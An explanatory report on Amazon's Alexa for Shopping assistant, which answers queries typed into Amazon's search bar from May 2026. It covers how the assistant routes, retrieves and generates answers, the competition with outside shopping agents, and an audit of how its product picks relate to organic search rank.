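# AI-generated answers in Amazon's search bar: how Alexa for Shopping works and what it does to product discovery, advertising and sellers

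## What changed in Amazon's search bar in May 2026

On 13 May 2026, Amazon introduced Alexa for Shopping, an AI shopping assistant that succeeded its earlier chatbot, Rufus. Shoppers can open it in a chat window, as they could Rufus, but it also answers some queries typed into the store's main search bar. The answers come from large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and write a reply piece by piece. Before the change, a search normally led to a list of products. Now some queries bring up written advice or a comparison, and some bring up a short generated summary above the list.

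Amazon earns most of its advertising revenue from paid places in that list, according to Modern Retail's *Why Amazon discontinued its AI-powered Rufus chatbot for Alexa shopping agent*. Anything that appears above the list or replaces it therefore matters to advertisers and sellers as well as shoppers.

### The search bar before the change

Amazon's search traditionally worked by keywords. A shopper typed "espresso machine" and Amazon returned a results page of products. That page includes organic listings, which Amazon's ranking places there without payment, and sponsored listings, which advertisers bid to place. Many of the products in both groups belong to third-party sellers, businesses that sell their goods through Amazon's store. Shoppers mostly had to compare the products themselves by opening one product page after another and reading the reviews.

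Rufus, which Amazon launched in February 2024, took over part of that job but was separate from the search bar. According to *Amazon puts Alexa inside the shopping search bar in AI push*, a Bloomberg report republished by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, the chatbot summarised product reviews and suggested purchases, and shoppers had to click a blue and orange icon to reach it. They then typed their questions into a separate chat bar or, as Amazon explained at the time, tapped a microphone and spoke. Amazon had trained Rufus on its product catalogue and on information from the internet, according to heise's *Amazon*, a report on the German and Austrian launch.

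Over the next two years Amazon added features to Rufus, including deal tracking and purchasing, but still labelled it a beta. It was also rebuilding Alexa, the voice assistant on its Echo smart speakers, around generative AI, and began to release the new version, Alexa+, in February 2025. Amazon then had two assistants that could help with shopping but did not share information. Rajiv Mehta, Amazon's vice president of conversational shopping, said in an interview for GeekWire's *Amazon unifies Alexa and Rufus as AI rivals move into online shopping* that customers would start a shopping "mission" with one assistant and then have to start again with the other.

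### The announcement of 13 May

Amazon merged Rufus and Alexa+ into Alexa for Shopping and put it in the search bar. The new search experience appears by default, so shoppers who never clicked on Rufus may now see its successor when they search for products. It is free to customers who sign in to their Amazon account, and they do not need an Echo device, the Alexa app or Prime, the company's paid subscription programme. Alexa+ costs $20 a month for people without Prime. The release covered only the United States, where Amazon expected it to reach all customers within about a week.

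Less of this was new than the change of name suggests. Modern Retail found the assistant very similar to Rufus in practice, and noted that Amazon had already been testing or gradually releasing many of its features in the preceding months, including the generated search responses and shopping guides. GeekWire reported that Rufus technology still runs parts of the service. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an independent analyst who follows Amazon, told Modern Retail that the launch was "a graduation party for Rufus", since the beta label had gone.

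The placement did change. The Next Web's *Amazon puts Alexa inside the search bar as agentic commerce heats up* compares the move to Google's addition of AI Overviews to web search, the generated summaries that now appear above many of Google's links. The comparison is fair as far as position goes, because text in the main search flow also reaches people who came to search and would not have opened a chatbot behind an icon.

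Amazon has since applied the new name retroactively. In its guide to the assistant, updated on 29 October 2026, Amazon dates the launch of "Alexa for Shopping" to February 2024, the month Rufus appeared. A count of the assistant's users over a year may therefore include months when it was still called Rufus.

### What a search can now return

The most obvious change is that shoppers can type a question into the search bar and get an answer. Amazon's examples include "What's a good skincare routine for men?" and "How to plan a unicorn-themed birthday party". Neither question names a product. A keyword search would have had to match the words against product listings, but the assistant can write a routine or a party plan and suggest products to go with it. Amazon's illustration of the party query shows a page of planning advice with recommended products in it.

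An answer need not involve a sale. In one of Amazon's scenarios, a customer types "An E07 error code is flashing on my dishwasher". The assistant replies that the code points to a drying problem and suggests some things to try before calling a technician, and a reset fixes the machine. The customer didn't mention the make, but the assistant had it from an earlier conversation, on an Echo device, about detergent pods for a Bosch dishwasher. Amazon wrote this scenario to promote the product, so it shows what the company wants the assistant to do, but not how often the assistant gets an error code right. Two people who type the same words may get different answers because the assistant draws on each customer's purchases, browsing and past conversations, including conversations with Alexa outside the store. Customers can review that history, ask the assistant what information it has about them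 and correct any errors.

Shoppers can also ask for product comparisons in the search bar. Amazon's examples are "Breville Barista Express vs Pro", which names two espresso machines, and "Compare Kindles", which leaves the assistant to work out which e-readers the shopper means. Shoppers can also select several products on the results page to see their features, prices and reviews side by side, or press a "Compare with Similar" button on a product's page.

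The search bar also handles questions about the shopper's account, including order lookups such as "When did I last order AA batteries?" or "Where is my order?" The useful part of the answer is a fact from Amazon's records, and in the second case the shopper is not looking for a product.

Shoppers do not have to ask a question to get an AI overview, which is a generated summary that appears either above search results or on a product's page. Overviews above search results describe a product category and what to look for in it. Amazon presents them as something to read before browsing, and the listings still appear underneath. Its announcement gives no example query for an overview, so it is unclear which category searches produce one. It is also unclear how many shoppers see overviews. In May, Amazon wrote that millions of customers already had them and that it was extending them to everyone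 in the United States. The October guide repeats this statement almost word for word, so it does not show whether the extension was complete by then.

For a larger purchase or an unfamiliar type of product, the assistant can write a shopping guide, which is longer than an overview and tailored to what the shopper says matters. Amazon suggests asking "What should I consider when shopping for a surfboard?" or "What do I need to create a home photography studio?" The guide compares features, prices and reviews, using information from the wider web as well as Amazon's store. Product pages have also gained a price history, which covers a full year with the new assistant, compared with 30 or 90 days with Rufus.

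The assistant can also buy an item automatically when its price falls to a level the shopper has set. It can search other retailers' online shops and buy eligible products there.

Many searches will look much as they did before. Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president who leads the teams working on Alexa, told Bloomberg that the way a shopper structures the search triggers the new results. Someone who types "pants" or "bananas" goes straight to the standard product listings. Bloomberg's account suggests that shoppers who name what they want in a word or two will notice little change. Shoppers who are still deciding, and who would previously have used the listings to make up their minds, are most likely to get AI-generated text.

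### Which features work in the app and which on the website

Accounts of the launch differ on where the generated answers appear. Bloomberg reported that queries on both the website and the mobile app produce them, and The Next Web likewise described customers typing into the search field on Amazon.com or in the app. Amazon's announcement is narrower, placing search-bar questions "in the Amazon Shopping app" and the overviews above search results there too.

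Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping*, a help page for customers, states that people can ask the assistant shopping questions both in the app and on Amazon.com, and the announcement tells desktop users to look for its icon at the top of the screen. So a customer at a computer can open the chat window and ask for a comparison or a shopping guide. It is unclear whether the same question typed into the website's search bar gets an answer or a list of results.

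| Feature | Shopping app | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Yes | Yes |
| Questions in the main search bar | Yes | Yes in The Star and The Next Web; Amazon mentions only the app |
| AI overviews above search results | Yes | Amazon mentions only the app |
| AI overviews and price history on product pages | Yes | Probably; Amazon sets no limit to the app |

Amazon's text is the better source here because it is first-hand and more specific. The company also kept the same wording when it updated the guide in October, more than five months after the launch, even though it had added several new features to the page by then. The broader press accounts may come from the summary at the head of the May announcement, which lists search-bar questions among the new features and then, in the next point, describes the assistant as available on "the Amazon Shopping app and website". A reader could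 easily combine the two. Amazon may also have brought the feature to some website users without changing its description. The safe reading is that search-bar answers and results-page overviews are features of the app, and that Amazon has not confirmed them for the website.

### Why Amazon put the assistant there

Amazon's stated reason is convenience, but its executives have been fairly open about the competition. "We face tons of competition", Rausch told Bloomberg, which reported that Amazon wants to keep shoppers from leaving for other sites or for chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. GeekWire interprets the launch similarly, saying that people have begun to ask general assistants what to buy and that Amazon wants both the research and the purchase to happen in its own store.

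Survey evidence suggests that much of the research happens outside Amazon. The market research firm Forrester reports in *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* (2026) that 71% of US online adults had used Google in the past month to search for products they were interested in buying, compared with 54% for Amazon, including Rufus. ChatGPT came third. Forrester ran the survey in February 2026, three months before the new search bar, and treats the result as a reversal because Amazon had overtaken Google a few years earlier as the place where Americans were most likely to go first.

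That last inference is less certain than the figures themselves, because the shares reflect which services people used at all in a month, not where they went first. Many respondents evidently used both Google and Amazon, since the shares add up to well over 100%. A shopper could start every search on Amazon and still count towards Google's 71%. The survey does support the conclusions that Amazon had no monopoly on product search before the change, and that in early 2026 Google was still a larger rival for product searches than the chatbots.

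Attempts to sell products through chatbots had produced mixed results by then. OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people complete a purchase inside ChatGPT, in September 2025 and withdrew it in March 2026 after low adoption. Google went ahead with checkout inside its assistant for retailers such as Walmart and Wayfair. Although Amazon competes with OpenAI, the two companies announced a partnership in February 2026 that included a $50 billion investment by Amazon in OpenAI.

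Amazon has meanwhile worked to keep other companies' software out of its store. By November 2025 it had blocked several of the crawlers (programs that read web pages automatically) that AI companies rely on. According to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025), it then also blocked the one ChatGPT uses to fetch live information when a user asks a question. In November it also sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser can shop on a user's behalf. Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was doing the shopping. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports that on 9 March 2026 a court barred Comet from making purchases on Amazon while the case continued. By the May launch, an appeals court had put at least part of that order on hold.

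The dispute widened in September 2026, when Amazon blocked Meta's AI agent, Muse. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from the assistant, citing security, privacy and transparency. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) adds that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

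Those reasons may be sincere, but Amazon also has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Next Web points out that if an outside agent compares the products and makes the purchase, nobody sees the sponsored listings that advertisers paid for. Amazon's own assistant keeps shoppers on Amazon's pages, where the company decides what appears next to an answer. Amazon has also begun selling ads inside the conversation.

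Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts on a 29 October call that few customers did much shopping through outside agents yet, because the experience was "still not great, nor more convenient than coming to a retailer directly". Constantin (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*, compares this with Meta's statement that shopping is already the top use of Muse. Both can be true, since a popular use of one new agent may still be a small share of all online shopping. But low use of outside agents is poor evidence of low demand while Amazon keeps some of them out of its store. Jassy expects to work with general-purpose agents eventually, but he expects Alexa for Shopping to remain the "primary shopping agent" for Amazon's own customers because it already has their purchase history, delivery address and payment details.

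### New features and new countries since May

On the day of that call, Amazon announced that the assistant could now carry out more than 100 everyday tasks across a customer's account. In the United States, customers can ask it to build a grocery list, edit a wedding registry, skip a recurring delivery or explain an unfamiliar charge. A new feature, "Update Me When", watches Amazon and the wider web for something the customer is waiting for, such as a new Kindle or an author's next book, and sends a notification when it appears. Most of these additions help customers manage their accounts, as the order lookups do, rather than choose products. On 6 November, Tate (2026) reported in *You'll soon be able to text Alexa to shop on Amazon* that Amazon was beginning to let invited US customers use the assistant by text message.

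Amazon offered the new assistant only in the United States for six months, then launched it in several other countries on 12 November 2026. In Canada, where Rufus had been available since 2024, Amazon planned to reach all customers within a week, on the same free terms as in the United States. *Amazon Launches Alexa for Shopping in Canada* (Blake, 2026) lists questions in the search bar, AI overviews above the results and shopping guides among the features available from the start, with price alerts to follow.

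MobiFlip's *Alexa für Shopping* (2026) reports that the German-language version opened on the same day to customers in Germany and Austria, in the app and on Amazon.de. Its effect on the search bar is less certain. Schock's *Alexa für Shopping startet in Deutschland* (2026) lists AI overviews in search results and on product pages but does not mention typed questions. Schock produced the article with AI tools, included only some of the features from Amazon's German announcement, and did not independently test the assistant, so the omission is weak evidence that the German search bar doesn't answer typed questions.

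Amazon also renamed Rufus to Alexa for Shopping in Japan on 12 November, according to CoRRiENTE's *Amazon、AIショッピングアシスタント「Rufus」を「Alexa for Shopping」に刷新* (2026). It had launched the assistant in France by 16 November as Alexa pour vos Achats. *Amazon a lancé Alexa pour vos Achats en France* (Boero, 2026) describes a free assistant that compares products, tracks prices and learns the customer's habits, and is available to every signed-in customer in the app and on Amazon.fr.

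## How a typed query becomes an AI answer

A shopper who types "Compare Kindles", one of Amazon's examples for the new search bar, should get a written comparison of e-readers with current prices, even though the query isn't phrased as a question. To produce the comparison, Amazon's software has to recognise the request, work out which devices it covers, collect facts about them, pass those facts to a language model and lay out the result on a phone screen.

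Amazon's engineers described most of these steps in articles from 2024 and 2025, when the assistant was still called Rufus. The articles are a reasonable guide to the present service because Rufus technology still runs parts of it. They are least reliable for the first step, in which the software picks out the queries that need an answer. People who opened Rufus had already chosen to use a chatbot, but the search bar receives every kind of query.

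### Recognising the request

On this step, Amazon's announcement says only that the search experience "recognizes when you're asking a question". Checking for question marks or words such as "what" would miss two of Amazon's examples, "Compare Kindles" and "Breville Barista Express vs Pro". Counting words would fail too, because "Compare Kindles" is shorter than "Apple iPhone 17", which still brings up the usual list of products, according to T3's *Alexa Plus is now your personal shopper on Amazon too*. The software must take some account of what the words mean, even if only through a list of triggers such as "compare" and "vs".

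Rufus had a separate model for this, the query planner. *How Rufus doubled their inference speed and handled Prime Day traffic*, an article by Amazon engineers for Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, explains that the planner works out whether the customer typed keywords or conversational language. It also prepares the search for evidence, which AWS calls "retrieval enhancement". The answering model cannot start writing until the planner has finished, so a slow planner delays the answer. For Amazon's annual Prime Day sale in 2024, the engineers limited the planner to 300 milliseconds.

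The planner is a language model. Such models normally generate text one token (a unit such as a word or punctuation mark) at a time, and each token requires a full pass through the network. Amazon's engineers added small networks that predict several upcoming tokens at once, and the system then checks which predictions fit together. According to AWS, this doubled the speed of generation and halved its cost.

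*Exploring Query Understanding for Amazon Product Search* (2024) describes a related model that processes natural-language queries and produces three signals. The first is the shopper's intent, and a search runs only when that intent is product search. The second is whether the shopper has changed the subject since the last query. The third is the question rewritten as keywords for the existing search engine, so "Compare Kindles" might become "kindle". The researchers tested the rewrites on real Amazon traffic by measuring how often a search returned irrelevant products or too few results.

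Amazon has not confirmed that the search bar now uses either model. It also has not published its criteria for telling a question from a search, or how often the software gets this wrong.

### Looking up the facts

A language model without outside information can only answer from what it learned in training. Amazon trained its custom model on its whole product catalogue, customer reviews, customers' questions and answers, and public web pages, as Amazon Science's *The technology behind Amazon’s GenAI-powered shopping assistant, Rufus* explains. But that data did not include Kindles released or price changes made after training. Retraining is too slow to keep the model up to date, since each round can take weeks or months, according to AWS's *How Rufus scales conversational shopping experiences to millions of Amazon customers*.

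Amazon therefore uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software first finds text relevant to the question and adds it to the model's input, and the model then writes an answer from that text. For "Compare Kindles", the catalogue could supply screen sizes and storage, reviews could show whether owners find one model heavy, and customers' questions might cover whether it works in the bath. AWS explained in 2024 that Rufus also drew on product information from Amazon's ordinary search results for the query. Those results could therefore affect which products the assistant recommended.

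Evidence can reach the model in two ways. One is for the software to include it from the start, when it is already clear what the model will need. For instance, a question about past purchases can arrive with the customer's order history attached. AWS says this saves extra calls to the model and makes the result more predictable.

The alternative is a tool call, in which the model sends a request to another program and waits for the result. It might check a live database for stock or run a web search. To compare four Kindles, it could request the specifications of all four at once, which is quicker than requesting them in turn. Tool calls can also carry out actions. If a shopper writes "Buy these headphones when they're 30% off", the model creates a record of the request, and ordinary software then monitors the price.

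For questions about products and trends, Rufus also retrieved material from outside publications, and Amazon named The New York Times, USA Today, Good Housekeeping and Vogue as sources. AWS says web retrieval "significantly reduced answer defects" but gives no figures.

Retrieval usually finds more text than the model needs, so the system has to choose which pieces to use. Amazon Science describes this choice as complex because the value of each source depends on the question, but it does not explain how Rufus chooses. For comparison, *Contextually Aware E-Commerce Product Question Answering using RAG* (Tangarajan, Rajasekar et al., 2025) describes a system at Flipkart, an Indian online retailer, that scores each piece of text by how close its meaning is to the question and keeps only the best matches. In the fashion category, keeping 15 pieces was enough to include the correct answer for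 98% of queries. The system then instructs the model to use only those pieces and to say when they do not contain the answer.

### Choosing a model

Rufus started with a single Amazon model, because most ready-made models did poorly on Amazon's shopping tests and others were larger, and therefore slower and more expensive. By November 2025 Amazon had added its own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. It runs them through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts models from several companies. Software called a router chooses a model for each request in real time.

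AWS gives "what is the wattage on this drill?" as an example of a question for a smaller, faster model. The answer is one number in the product listing, so once the system has retrieved the listing, the model only has to find the number and repeat it. A larger model would give the same answer but take longer and cost more, and a shop of Amazon's size receives many questions like this. "Planning a camping trip" is different because the model has to work out what the trip requires, possibly search the web, and keep track of a longer conversation.

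"Compare Kindles" falls somewhere between the two. Each fact is as simple as a drill's wattage, but the model also has to compare several devices and explain which differences matter. Amazon has not disclosed which model would handle this query.

The criteria for choosing a model are also a little unclear. Amazon lists capability, speed and answer quality, while AWS lists answer quality, speed and engagement. Engagement could conflict with speed and quality. A model whose answers prompt three follow-up questions may look engaging, though the shopper might have preferred one complete answer.

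### Writing the answer and filling in the prices

The chosen model writes its answer token by token, and Rufus streams the text so that shoppers can read the beginning while the model writes the rest. To reduce waiting, Rufus also uses continuous batching, which lets a new request start as soon as any answer in the current batch is complete. Older systems wait for the longest answer in a batch before starting the next batch.

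Amazon trained the model to add markup that specifies how each part of the answer should appear on the screen. The software then queries Amazon's internal systems and inserts the right data as the answer streams, a step Amazon Science calls hydration. In a comparison of Kindles, for example, the model could mark where a product card goes, and the software would fill in the name, picture and current price.

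This division of labour makes some errors less likely than others. A price that comes straight from a database should be right even if the model learned an old one in training, but the model can still make mistakes in the sentences around it. If it writes that one Kindle is the cheapest when a discount has just made another one cheaper, the text won't match the prices on the cards. Streaming also makes errors harder to catch, because a check on the complete answer would come after the shopper had read part of it.

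### Learning from shoppers' feedback

Shoppers can rate an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Amazon uses these ratings for reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers like those that earned approval. According to AWS, the Rufus team also has a language model grade answers for accuracy, and measures speed, repeat use and the number of turns in a conversation.

Ratings are better evidence that an answer is clear than that it is correct. A shopper can tell immediately whether a comparison of Kindles is clear, but is unlikely to know whether the stated battery life is correct until the device arrives. Training on ratings alone could therefore reward confident mistakes, which may be partly why accuracy is graded separately. Amazon has not published the results.

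### Why two shoppers can get different answers

In Amazon's dishwasher example, the assistant could interpret the E07 code because it had the make, Bosch, from an earlier conversation. Manufacturers choose their own error codes, so without that conversation the assistant would have to ask for the make, give general advice or guess. The model may be the same in both cases, but only the first input includes the word "Bosch".

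Amazon calls this feature account memory. It has not explained how a remembered detail gets into the model's input, though the two methods that AWS describes for order history are the likely candidates. Software that adds remembered details from the start may include irrelevant ones, while a model that has to request them may fail to do so when they are needed. Tangarajan and colleagues' system at Flipkart puts information about the user after the product facts in the model's instructions, to give the facts priority.

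Memory usually changes the emphasis of an answer more than its meaning. If a customer with a golden retriever asks about a Roomba robot vacuum, the assistant highlights how well it picks up pet hair. In an example from HomePage News' *Amazon touts Alexa for Shopping as next step in conversational commerce*, someone in a small flat who asks about coffee machines may be shown a compact one. Two people who type "Compare Kindles" could likewise see the same devices with different features listed first. As of November 2025, Amazon also planned to extend the memory to customers' activity on Kindle, Prime Video and Audible.

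Inferences from past behaviour can be wrong. The person who asked about detergent pods for a Bosch dishwasher may have been shopping for a parent. The memory is also tied to a profile, so inferences about one family member are likely to affect the answers given to others who share it. Shoppers can correct such mistakes in conversation or on Amazon's About You page. Outside researchers face a harder problem, because the answer they get on a new test account may differ from what an established customer would see.

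### How other retailers sort queries

Other retailers have published much more than Amazon about how their software sorts queries. Their systems address the same problem and have published error rates, so they serve as comparisons, though not as evidence of how Amazon's system works.

*Flippi* (Rajasekar, Tangarajan and colleagues, 2025) describes Flipkart's shopping assistant. The assistant first rewrites the shopper's message so it makes sense without the earlier conversation. A small language model then assigns the message to one of eight intents, each with its own procedure for producing a reply.

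| Flippi's intent | Typical query | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for products | Finding or exploring products | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Product question | Specifications or warranty of one item | 45.5% | 83.3% |
| Comparison | "RAM of iPhone 14 vs Samsung S23" | 56.5% | 94.6% |
| Offers | Discounts and sale events | 96.6% | 98.4% |
| After purchase | Deliveries, refunds, cancellations | 99.0% | 97.6% |
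| Store FAQ | "How to order?" | 68.8% | 75.3% |
| Direct reply | Greetings, "What is an OLED display" | 85.6% | 87.1% |
| Not applicable | Anything unrelated to shopping | 71.9% | 75.4% |

Recall is the share of queries of a given type that the model labels correctly. Precision is the share of queries given a label that actually belong to that type. Flippi's overall accuracy is about 97%, but its precision on comparisons is 56.5%. These percentages would fit a test in which the model correctly labelled 52 of 55 comparisons but also labelled 40 other queries as comparisons. Because product searches are far more common, mislabelling even a small fraction of them can produce more errors than correct results in a rare category. If Amazon ever published a single accuracy figure for its search bar, that figure could hide the same problem.

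Once Flippi has routed a query as a comparison, another language model extracts the product names, using up to eight products from the previous turn to complete any that the shopper shortened. If the message contains no product name, the assistant asks for one. Flippi then selects the 20 features of each product that matter most for the question, and a language model writes a summary of pros and cons with a one-sentence verdict. When Rajasekar and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the results, the verdicts scored 88% for correctness.

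The intent classifier in Flipkart's product question-answering system, described by Tangarajan and colleagues, is 93.17% accurate, so it misroutes about 68 in every 1,000 queries, although not all of these errors do harm. The classifier gives each possible intent a probability, and the software then calculates the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread: H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. If three intents have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is about 0.57 bits and the system retrieves data for the leading intent only. If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the entropy is about 1.56 bits, close to the maximum for three intents, and the system can retrieve data for all of them, so it can still answer correctly when the leading intent is wrong.

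The classifier does much worse on general searches, which are supposed to leave the question-answering system. It recognised only 61.29% of them and labelled the rest as product questions. This is the closest published figure to the decision Amazon's search bar has to make, but it comes from a different kind of assistant, where most messages were questions about products.

A third approach, used in *MACS* (2026), a framework for shopping assistants, is to catch common requests such as "compare" and "add to cart" with keyword rules and send only the ambiguous ones to a language model. "Compare Kindles" would probably not reach the language model at that stage. The rules are fast and predictable, but they can fail when a keyword has another meaning, for example in the title of a book.

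JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer, sorts queries by complexity, not by whether they are questions. *Probe-then-Plan* (Chen, Zhai and Li, 2026) describes how a very small language model does the sorting. It sends about 80% of queries, such as "iPhone 17", straight to ordinary search. For the rest, the software runs a quick trial search and gives the results to a larger model, which looks for problems and writes better queries. A search for "bottoms match green shirt" mostly returned shirts, so the larger model replaced it with "khakis" and "jeans".

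The company tested this for two weeks on 10% of live traffic to its AI search. The share of users who bought something rose by 0.89% and the value of sales by 0.57%. Among queries that took the complex route, the increases were 4.10% and 2.59%. The overall gains are a little over a fifth of these, about what one would expect if the new method affected a fifth of queries. The gains are evidence for looking at the results before rewriting a query, but they don't show that routing raises sales, because the control group already had a planning model and the change Chen and colleagues tested was the trial search.

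### Queries that could go either way

"Best running shoes" could come from someone who wants to browse well-rated shoes or from someone who wants advice on how to choose them. Rausch says the structure of a search triggers the AI results, but structure can't distinguish these two shoppers, because both type the same three words. Flippi would probably treat the query as a product search, showing some shoes and asking a follow-up question about the shopper's preferences. Amazon's AI overviews can have a similar effect, since they put advice above the listings without removing them. A shopper who only wanted the list would have to scroll past the advice. Amazon has not confirmed whether this query produces an overview.

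A shopper who types "laptop for college" gives a purpose but no budget, screen size or course of study. *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (2025) describes an early version of a shopping assistant that handles such messages with two simultaneous calls to a language model. One call classifies the shopper's intent as unclear or precise, and the other generates product searches from the conversation, the pages the shopper has viewed and the cart. The assistant then asks a question or shows representative products if the intent is unclear, or recommends a specific item if it is precise.

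An architecture student and a history student may need quite different laptops, so asking the shopper a question is probably the better response here. JD.com's method would more likely turn the purpose into a specification, as it did when it changed "bird watching camera" to "telephoto camera". That saves the shopper a step but builds in an assumption about what a college student needs, which the shopper may never see.

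Misrouting a query affects the shopper differently depending on the direction of the error. If the software treats "Compare Kindles" as keywords, the shopper gets a list of Kindles, perhaps with some cases and chargers, and has to compare them by hand. That was normal before May 2026, and the shopper can still open the chat window. If the software treats a plain search as a question, the shopper waits for text they didn't ask for and may see fewer products. This mistake is harder to notice because a well-written answer with four products doesn't show how many others a list would have included.

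Mistaking a question about an existing order for a product search can cost the shopper money. HomePage News gives the example "Where are my AA batteries?", which should bring up the order's expected arrival time. If it brought up battery listings instead, the shopper might buy a second pack while the first is on its way. A correctly routed query can still get a harmful answer, such as advice for the wrong make of dishwasher, which would look as authoritative as the right advice.

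No setting removes all of these errors. If Amazon requires more certainty before it shows an answer, fewer ordinary searches will produce unwanted text, but more real questions will return only a list of results. Amazon has not disclosed how much certainty it requires or whether it measures success by satisfaction, sales or something else.

### What Amazon has disclosed in 2026

Amazon's newer publications add little about the search bar. The October update of its guide repeats the May sentence about recognising questions, and its summary of a podcast with its retail chief, Doug Herrington, describes the result as an answer "instead of just a list of products". Neither explains what determines whether the software shows an answer or just a list.

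The AWS Agentic Shopping Assistant, a product for other retailers, comes closer to a technical account. Amazon says the product's architecture and starter code are "inspired by learnings from" Alexa for Shopping. GeekWire reports that it runs on the same technology, but Amazon's wording could also describe a new system that follows similar principles. The fashion brand Kate Spade has used the product to build a gift adviser with Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 model, but that does not show which models Amazon uses in its own store.

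According to Amazon slides (2026), Rufus handled 3 million tokens a minute on Prime Day 2025, and 99% of its responses met a one-second limit. It ran on more than 120,000 of Amazon's own chips, up from 80,000 for an earlier Prime Day. The token figure is hard to reconcile with AWS's statement that Rufus faced "millions of queries per minute" in 2024, since 3 million tokens would allow only about one word per query. The two counts probably cover different things, and neither measures the quality of the answers.

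Amazon has not published a current list of models or the rules for choosing between them. It has not explained how much weight the assistant gives to a seller's description when reviews contradict it, or which remembered details can influence an answer. It is also unknown whether the search bar and the chat window use the same procedure, so the same question might get a different answer in each. Amazon has released no error rate for the answers themselves and warns only, on its help page, that the assistant "may not always get things right".

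## Which products the assistant recommends

When a shopper asks for the best queen mattress, Alexa for Shopping recommends a handful of products. Amazon has not explained how the assistant chooses them, but outsiders can compare them with ordinary search results. Autopilot, a company that sells services to help brands appear in AI recommendations, made one of the first large comparisons in May and June 2026.

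Nearly two-thirds of the assistant's picks in the audit were outside the top ten organic listings, and two in five were not on the results page. The same figures imply that products near the top of the page were several times more likely to be recommended than products further down, although some trade publications took them to mean that the assistant ignores search rank.

### How Autopilot compared picks with search results

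PPC Land, an advertising news site, reports that Amazon offers no programming interface for querying the assistant. Collecting its recommendations automatically is risky because Amazon detects automated visits and may block the visitor or change the results. Autopilot's staff therefore typed in the queries by hand, according to MerchantSpring's *The Third Shelf* (2026), an article based on a podcast interview with Autopilot's chief executive, Christian Umbach.

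The team stayed logged in to a single US account. For each product type, they ran an ordinary search, such as "queen mattress", and recorded the organic and sponsored listings. They then asked the assistant a question, such as "what is the best queen mattress?", and recorded the products it recommended. If it named only one or two, they asked for others, up to ten.

Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's AI Doesn't Read the Rankings* reports 12,810 picks across 1,963 queries, or about 6.5 per query. None of the queries named a brand. The results pages held roughly 110,000 listings, or 56 per page. Autopilot ran about 200 to 250 queries in each of several categories, including clothing, supplements, beauty, and home and kitchen.

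| Where the pick appeared on the results page | Share of picks |
|---|---|
| In the organic top ten | 36.1% |
| Lower among the organic listings | About 20.6% |
| Only as a sponsored listing | About 2.4% |
| Nowhere on the visible page | 40.9% |

The two middle rows follow from Marketplace Pulse's advertising figures. Of all picks, 14.3% had a sponsored listing on the page, and 83% of those also ranked organically. The other 17% were there only because an advertiser had paid. Multiplying 14.3% by 17% puts these at roughly 310 picks, or about 2.4% of the total. Umbach gives the same percentage.

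In the last row, "nowhere" means not on the first page of results. A mattress in 70th place would normally be on the second page, so it would count as "nowhere" even though Amazon's search had found it. The 40.9% may therefore include products that just missed the first page as well as products few shoppers would ever scroll to.

### First picks and later picks

About 55% of the assistant's first picks were among the top ten organic search results, compared with about 18% of its eighth picks. The headline figure of 63.9% outside the top ten is an average over all positions, so it depends partly on how many picks the auditors asked for. For first picks alone, it would have been about 45%.

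The follow-up requests may also have pushed the later picks further down the page. A shopper who asks what else there is wants products not yet named, and the assistant will often have named the best-known mattresses by then. The figure for first picks is more relevant to someone who buys the first recommendation, while the average better describes a shopper who asks for a long list. The audit has no data on how many shoppers ask for one.

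About 53% of supplement picks came from the organic top ten, compared with 36% of picks overall. Clothing had the lowest share. Each category had at least 200 queries, so the gap of 17 percentage points between supplements and the overall figure is unlikely to be due to chance.

Umbach attributes the result for clothing to personal taste. If Amazon knows that a customer buys blue shirts, the assistant may recommend blue shirts that rank low in a general search. Amazon's product numbering could also contribute. A clothing brand with 100 products may have 10,000 listings, because each combination of size and colour can have its own product number. If the search page showed a shirt in white and the assistant recommended it in blue, an audit that compared product numbers would count them as two products. Umbach describes the picks as product numbers but does not say whether his team grouped the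 variants.

### Whether the assistant ignores search rank

Marketplace Pulse calls rank the one thing the assistant "most conspicuously declines to follow". Waters (2026), in *Does Alexa for Shopping care about organic search rankings?*, goes further and tells sellers that their organic rankings "won't help" them with the assistant. Both rely on the finding that most picks came from outside the top ten, but neither conclusion can be judged without knowing how many picks would come from there if the assistant ignored rank.

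If Amazon offered 1,000 queen mattresses, an assistant that chose at random would take about 1% of its picks from the top ten. In Autopilot's audit, 36% of picks came from the top ten. Even among the eighth picks, the share was 18%.

Random choice from the whole catalogue is an easy baseline to beat, because the catalogue includes products that no sensible adviser would recommend. A stricter test is to consider only the picks that appeared on the results page. The organic top ten made up about 18% of the listings on an average page but 61% of the picks found there (36.1 out of 59.1). If the assistant had chosen from the page without regard to rank, or to anything connected with rank, those two percentages should have been close.

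This seems to conflict with MerchantSpring's claim that a product in the organic top ten has only about a 6% chance of being recommended. MerchantSpring credits the calculation to Marketplace Pulse, whose article on the audit does not contain it. The other figures imply a much higher chance. About 4,620 of the 12,810 picks (36.1%) came from the top ten, and the 1,963 results pages had 19,630 top-ten places in total, which gives a chance of about 24%. Even if the assistant had picked only from the top ten, the chance could not have exceeded 65%, because it named only 6.5 products per query.

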